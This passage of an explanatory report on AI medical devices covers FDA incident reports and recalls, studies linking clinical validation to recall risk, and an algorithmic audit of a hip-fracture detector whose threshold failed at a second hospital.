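Both are likely when an artery tears during an operation. According to the lawsuit, an Acclarent representative was in the room during the May 2023 operation, and some of the patient's blood landed on the representative. A missed diagnosis is much harder to spot. If software wrongly clears a mammogram and the woman finds a lump two years later, her doctor may not know that software had read the image. A doctor who does know will also know that every screening method misses some cancers.

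Suppose a system normally misses 10% of cancers and a fault raises this to 20%. Half of the women with missed cancers would have had the same result without the fault, and it may be impossible to tell from any one case whether the fault caused the miss. Each doctor sees one missed cancer, which is unfortunate but not surprising. The fault becomes visible only when somebody counts the misses among many women.

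A model that ranks patients badly may leave even less evidence. The care-management algorithm worked as designed and predicted cost accurately, and the patients passed over by the programme probably never knew that an algorithm had ranked them. Doctors and patients therefore had no incident to report, although the algorithm affected far more people than a faulty surgical instrument would.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. Only 115 of them mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern broken parts or contain too little detail to identify a cause. The FDA's list is incomplete, so the true total is probably higher.

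Reports about an AI model's judgement can be hard to interpret. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the display of data and some to "user confusion", but declined to explain each case fully. A report from June 2025 claimed that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse prenatal ultrasound scans, had labelled the wrong parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. None of these reports mentioned harm to a patient. They probably exist because a person could check the software's answer against the heart trace or the scan.

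### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an incident report because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. A recalled product can stay on the market. In TruDi's September 2023 recall, hospitals kept the equipment and waited for new software.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. They counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault in three products could count as three recalls. The study, in *JAMA Health Forum*, sorted the recalls by the cause that the manufacturer gave. These four causes cover all but two of them:

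| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

An AI device can be recalled for reasons unrelated to its AI. The physical and biochemical hazards almost certainly had other causes, and a bad sensor can make a scanner produce a wrong measurement. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 109 diagnostic or measurement errors came from a machine-learning model.

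Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues say is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This comparison concerns the timing of recalls, so it does not mean that AI devices are twice as likely to be recalled. Part of the difference may be because many of the devices were new. Any recall of a device cleared ten months before the study, for example, would have come within a year.

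Another of the study's estimates avoids this problem by accounting for how long each device had been on the market. By this estimate, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that, so the yearly risk did fall with time. This fits the suggestion that clearance misses some faults that appear soon after hospitals start using a device. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

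### Whether clinical testing prevents recalls

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. If 3% of devices with reported validation had a recall, for example, this odds ratio would imply a recall for about 8% of those without it.

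The association with company type was stronger. Publicly listed companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products quickly, and they call for further study. A simpler explanation is that listed companies sell more units, so more hospitals can notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use.

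Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in their sample. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information on this point. But the gap narrowed after adjustment for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology product that combined software and hardware, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty was large, with 95% intervals of 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%.

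The smaller gap may understate the value of testing because the researchers also adjusted for problems that hospitals and manufacturers had reported. If a lack of testing leads to more of these problems, and they then lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of the harm. Both studies are observational, so they cannot establish that testing a given device would have prevented its recall. The earlier examples, in which tests on new patients exposed faults that no recall had revealed, are at least as strong a reason to test devices before clearance.

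Combining software with hardware made a larger difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of these products, compared with 2.1% of the standalone software. Standalone software may fail less often because it has no parts to break or lose calibration, but people may also notice a faulty instrument more readily than a faulty diagnosis. Companies can also correct software through ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues did not count unless the company labelled them as recalls. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that diagnostic software is accurate.

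Many of the faults that led to recalls did not appear in incident reports. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found no matching entry in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some manufacturers may have discovered the fault themselves, and a search by product name can miss reports that use a different name.

Incident reports are still worth collecting. Manufacturers had recalled 21 of the 77 devices with an entry (27%), compared with 22 of the 826 without one (2.7%). Some of this association is automatic, because European safety notices announce manufacturers' corrective actions, so a notice and an American recall may concern the same fault.

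### Monitoring devices after clearance

The FDA has lost some of the staff who understood these systems best. Current and former employees told Reuters that one of its units had about 40 AI scientists in early 2025 and that about 15 of them left or lost their jobs in that year's cuts. The scientists had tried to "break" manufacturers' models by testing them in different clinical situations and checking whether performance declined over time. Two former employees said some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. The health department, which oversees the FDA, said the agency still applied the same rigorous standards and was continuing to recruit.

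*ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) announced in August 2026 that ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation outside the agency, had opened its reporting network to AI errors. The network gives hospitals another place to report a problem and may help them learn from one another. It still depends on somebody noticing the problem, so it is unlikely to pick up many missed diagnoses.

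A second ECRI project could do more about these problems. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI wants American hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. The FDA has separately described its work on real-world performance and asked how organisations evaluate devices already in use.

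Such a programme could record how many patients a device had assessed and what happened to them, which incident counts leave out. As in breast screening, the diagnoses needed to measure accuracy can take years to arrive. In the meantime, hospitals can monitor a model's inputs and scores, or audit it themselves.

Schabacker also questioned how much a clinician's check of the AI's work protects hospitals. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray, but it can't learn from a brief glance how often doctors catch the AI's serious errors. He advised hospitals to decide, before buying a device, how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it out of use.

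The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk AI systems after sale. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as the National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk systems. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to issue safety notices when they correct a fault.

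## A hip-fracture detector examined by audit

While regulators who rely on incident reports must wait for someone to notice a fault, an auditor can look for faults before doctors use a system on patients. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) did this with their own detector of hip fractures, which are breaks at the upper end of the thigh bone.

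In up to 10% of suspected hip fractures, the first X-ray does not show a fracture and the patient needs a further scan. Only about a third of these patients have a fracture. Reading the first X-ray more accurately could spare some patients a scan and get others to surgery sooner.

The team trained a neural network on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, and 11% of the images showed a fracture. They left out the roughly 27% of available hips that had metal implants, so the detector can't assess patients who already have these implants.

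### The comparison with radiologists

The researchers tested the model and five radiologists on 400 new images from the same hospital, half of them with a fracture. The radiologists used diagnostic-quality screens but had no information about the patients' symptoms. For each image they chose one of four answers: "definitely fracture", two uncertain answers that called for further imaging, and "no fracture".

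| | Model | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.969 (all five combined) |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 94.5% (best individual) |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 97.5% (best individual) |

The model's lead over the radiologists is smaller than the AUROCs suggest. The model found 191 of the 200 fractures, only two more than the most sensitive radiologist. In the main analysis, the team also counted a radiologist's answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a missed fracture, because they wanted to know whether the model could make further imaging unnecessary. When they counted that answer as a detection, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985, and its 95% confidence interval (0.958 to 1.000) included the model's AUROC.

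### A threshold that did not transfer

Before the test, the team had used the development data to set the model's threshold at 0.62 to match the best radiologist's sensitivity. They then tried the model on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
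| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

At the original threshold, the model missed 10 of the 40 Stanford fractures. With so few cases, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, all well below 95.5%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that the drop would make the system clinically unusable at the new site.

As in the breast-screening example, the AUROC barely changed, but the old threshold no longer worked. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to catch nearly all the fractures. They chose that value after seeing the results on the same 81 images, so the 97.4% figure is probably too favourable.

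Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), includes a draft of the study in which the team said they had no reasonable explanation for the shift. One possible explanation, suggested by the Scottish mammograms, is that Stanford's equipment processed images differently, but the team did not test this.

### Ten errors in 400 images

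On the Adelaide images, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. A radiologist reviewed all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints were unusually common among them. The team then checked the 400 images again and found six hips with Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal renewal of bone and can leave it misshapen, or a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint). The model was wrong about three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm. Its error rate was 50% for these abnormal hips, compared with 2.5% overall.

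Another of the missed fractures was badly displaced, meaning the broken pieces had moved well out of line, and a doctor would consider it easy to detect. The saliency maps suggest a possible explanation. The model tended to focus on the inner edge of the bone, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. In this image, the displaced pieces happened to form a curve that looked intact. The researchers cautioned that little can be learned from a single error, and saliency maps are also weak evidence.

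Oakden-Rayner says in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) that these risks "were only detected via audit". That is fair for the abnormal bones and the displaced fracture, but the team found the unsuitable threshold, the fault likely to harm the most patients, through external validation. Of every 1,000 patients with a fracture, the model would miss about 45 at the sensitivity measured in Adelaide and 250 at the sensitivity measured at Stanford.

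### Defining the task and listing the risks

The audit followed a method that Liu, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed, using the detector as their example. They adapted the method from Raji and colleagues' framework for AI in general. The steps are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing, reflection and a plan for the next audit.

During scoping, the auditor writes down what the system is for and what it should improve. The detector was meant to find hip fractures on X-rays, after which the hospital would admit the patient under its orthopaedic team and order more imaging if necessary. The intended benefits included earlier surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. These details affect how serious an error is. If a hospital instead used a negative result to send patients home without a doctor's review, each missed fracture would be much more dangerous. The auditor also names any outcomes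 so severe that they should never happen.

Mapping starts with identifying the people and data needed for the audit. The auditor then traces what happens to the patient and the image before and after the model produces its answer. In this system, software first located each hip and excluded those with metal implants, so a mistake at that stage could affect the result before the fracture detector ran. Auditors also look up known problems with similar systems. For this detector, they could have found *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), whose title describes a shortcut to check for.

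Mapping includes a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. For each step in the process, the auditor asks how it could fail, what might cause the failure and what would happen to the patient. The auditor then scores each risk so that the most pressing ones can come first. The hip audit used two scores:

- Severity ran from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death, and an extreme loss of trust).
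- Occurrence ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day).

The auditor combines the scores into a risk priority number, usually by multiplying them. The scores in this example are invented:

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is wrong for a new hospital, so the model misses many fractures | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Model misses an obvious fracture | 4 | 1 | 4 |
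| Model raises a false alarm in a patient with Paget's disease | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Result arrives a few minutes late | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The threshold would clearly come first. But a rare catastrophe, an occasional false alarm and a daily nuisance all get a 4, so the auditor still has to use judgement.

Engineers often include a detection score, which measures how likely staff are to catch a failure before it does harm. The hip audit left it out because, in the hospital's existing workflow, staff could not easily have detected most of the failures. Nearly every risk would have had the same detection score, so multiplying by it would have done little to change their order. Scoring detection would be more useful in a hospital where a radiologist promptly checked every result, because the radiologist would catch some kinds of error more easily than others.

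### Collecting the evidence

Artifact collection means gathering the documents, data and software that the tests will need. The hip auditor obtained the test images, their saliency maps, the model and its design documents. Liu and colleagues also ask for a description of the training data, but consider access to the data itself a low priority, because a network's errors on its training images do not reliably predict its faults in use. A description can be more helpful; if it listed very few patients with Paget's disease, for example, an auditor would know to test that group.

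### What each kind of test can find

In exploratory error analysis, the auditor looks through the system's errors for patterns and for mistakes that a doctor would find surprising. The team discovered the problem with abnormal bones this way. Nobody has to suspect a fault beforehand, but the method can find only faults that caused errors in the available cases. If the 400 images had included no patients with Paget's disease, the auditor would have missed the problem. The method also misses correct answers based on a shortcut, because the auditor looks only at errors.

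Subgroup testing measures performance separately for different kinds of cases. Some groups come from information that hospitals already record, such as age and sex. Others require a specialist to decide which differences matter for the task and label the images. In this audit, a radiologist did this for the location of each fracture and how far the bone had moved. The auditor can also test groups found in the error analysis.

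| Group | Images | Model's AUROC | Radiologists' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Moderately displaced fractures | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw nothing obviously abnormal in the subgroup results. However, subtle fractures were the only group in which the radiologists had a higher AUROC than the detector, and these are the fractures doctors most need help with. The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only nine cases, but it is worth testing on more cases.

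The table also doesn't show the displaced fracture that the model missed. That fracture presumably scored higher than nearly all the intact hips but still fell below the threshold. An auditor should therefore count the missed cases in each group as well as calculate the group's AUROC.

In adversarial testing, the auditor tries to make the system fail by altering the input or picking unusually difficult cases. The paired test with ink on moles is an example. The hip-fracture paper reports no such test, but one might have helped to explain the Stanford result. The team could have altered the sharpness and contrast of the Adelaide images to resemble Stanford's. If the scores had then fallen, image processing would have been the likely cause, because the fractures were the same.

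### Auditing without the model's code

The hip auditor had helped develop the model and had full access to it. A hospital that buys a commercial product usually can't see the code. Liu and colleagues argue that such a hospital can get most of the same benefit from what they call a black box audit, in which it submits its own cases through a website or programming interface and examines the answers. This is enough for all three kinds of test, as long as the developer lets the hospital submit as many images as it needs, including altered ones.

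The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a practical version of such checks for British hospitals, using the example of a tool that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The hospital first runs the tool in "shadow mode", with the results hidden from clinicians. Staff compare these results with the radiologists' reports, and an expert reviews the images where the two differ.

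The hospital can then calculate how much the tool might add:

enhanced detection rate = confirmed cases that only the tool found / all confirmed cases.

Suppose the radiologists missed five of 50 confirmed cases and the tool flagged three of those five. The enhanced detection rate is 3 / 50, or 6%.

This comparison doesn't catch errors that the radiologist and the tool share. If both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts the case as a correct negative, and the tool's sensitivity looks too high. A hospital can reduce the problem by asking an expert to reread a random sample of the cases that both called negative, or by checking later scans.

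Once the tool is in use, staff can track how often it disagrees with radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits could prompt a review of the affected cases. Staff can notice such a rise without knowing who was right, as long as they measure disagreement the same way each time. The guidance also lists questions for suppliers, including whether they retest performance when a hospital gets a new scanner. Since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images, including the version in use. The inventory would help staff connect a change in results with an update to the AI, although they would also need to record updates to the imaging machines.

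### Deciding what to do about a fault

In the reflection step, the auditor compares the results with the system's intended use and recommends what to do. A developer can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, change the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital can't change the model, but it can require a doctor to check certain results, exclude some patients from the system's use or stop using it altogether.

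The auditor recommended monitoring the hip detector for false positives in patients with deformed bones. If further evidence confirmed the problem, the developers could exclude these patients from the detector's intended use. That would work only if staff could identify them before the model ran, and a patient who arrives in pain may have Paget's disease with no diagnosis on record. Liu and colleagues also warn that moving certain groups to a separate care pathway could give them worse care.

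Hospitals can agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which they immediately withdraw the system. If a hospital had set the limit at 90% sensitivity, a result of 75% would have led it to withdraw the system without debating whether it was still useful. The auditor then writes a report and plans the next audit, using the first risk scores as a baseline. Staff should also report near misses, because another hospital using the same product may not have the safeguard that prevented harm.

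### Difficulties with the method

Risk scores are subjective. One auditor might give a failure 2 for both severity and occurrence, for a product of 4, while another gives it 3 for both, for a product of 9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such analyses can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. They say that the product should help decide which risks to examine first, but that it does not measure safety and should have no pass mark. Using it this way limits the damage from a poor score but doesn't help with risks that nobody lists. In the hip study, the groups chosen in advance did not include patients with abnormal bones, and the team found the problem with these patients only by looking at the errors.

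Once a system is in use, auditors may also lack the diagnoses they need to recognise its errors. This is less of a problem for hip fractures than for breast cancers, because hip fractures usually lead to surgery soon afterwards, which can confirm the diagnosis. The 400 test images came from a set of 4,577 hips, in which surgery had confirmed 91.4% of the fractures. When firm diagnoses are missing, Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as adverse-event registers and user feedback, and stating its limits. But these sources have the same weakness as incident reports.

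Small subgroups make the results uncertain. With three errors in six hips, the true error rate for abnormal bones could plausibly be from 12% to 88%. An auditor who looks at enough groups will also find some with high error rates just by chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to discover possible problems, not to prove them. This is reasonable if somebody then checks the finding in a larger sample. Their own set of 4,577 hips would have been a good place to start, because it would contain about 69 hips with abnormal bones if these were as common there as in the 400 test images. The paper does not report a search for them.

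Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. Liu and colleagues say developers should provide a way to test the product and describe the training data, which they can do without giving away the code or the data itself. But developers are free to ignore this recommendation, and several declined even to share their skin-cancer classifiers with DeGrave's team. Hospitals probably have the most influence before they buy, when they can make access for testing a condition of the contract.

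Audits also take time and need people who understand both the medicine and the software. Oakden-Rayner accepts in her thesis that such work is time-consuming, but calls labelling, subgroup testing and audits the only reliable ways available to make up for the weaknesses of current tests. Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out audits, but recommend that developers and users share the work. Reviewing the hip detector's ten errors might take an afternoon, while labelling hundreds of images by type of fracture takes much longer. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to put most of their effort into checking high-risk uses, so that the checks do not cancel out the time AI saves.

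### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues published the first large estimate in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota, they analysed 2,425 American hospitals' responses to a 2023 survey and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Tradeoffs (2025), a health policy news outlet, reports both figures as shares of the hospitals that use AI.

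The figures probably refer to hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. If hospitals that had tested only a few are included, the figures from the same year's survey are 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. By 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive models said they had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% said so for bias. Local testing is fairly common and seems to be increasing.

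These answers do not show how thorough the tests were. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that survey respondents are asked what proportion of their hospital's models have been evaluated on local data. A hospital that calculated a single AUROC could give the same answer as one that had done a full audit. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes a data science team that judged a heart failure readmission model mainly by its AUROC, which met the usual standard. The hip-fracture detector would have passed such a test at Stanford.

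Testing is also less common where hospitals may need it most. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models they had built themselves than models from their records supplier. The Epic Sepsis Model came from a records supplier. *Health Affairs* data cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* also show that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to evaluate their models. These hospitals have fewer specialists to do the work, and their patients may differ more from those in the training data.

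### Whether audits have improved care

There is little evidence yet that audits have changed systems in use. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that a breast-screening tool in routine use at a clinic needed a new threshold after a software upgrade, but the details closely match the Scottish study of Mia, which used past mammograms. If this is the same case, it is good evidence that local testing can find and partly repair a fault, but not that such testing has protected patients.

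The University of Adelaide said in 2022 that the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists was adding audits to its practice standards. But in May 2026, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* found that many radiology tools were in use with limited monitoring, so clinicians had to work out which results were reliable. It recommended that policymakers consider requiring suppliers to provide ways to monitor their products.

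No published study appears to have measured whether patients do better at hospitals that audit their AI. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned to test the hip detector in a randomised trial, which could establish whether it helps patients. To measure the benefit of auditing, researchers would need to compare hospitals that regularly audit a product with hospitals that use the same product without regular audits.
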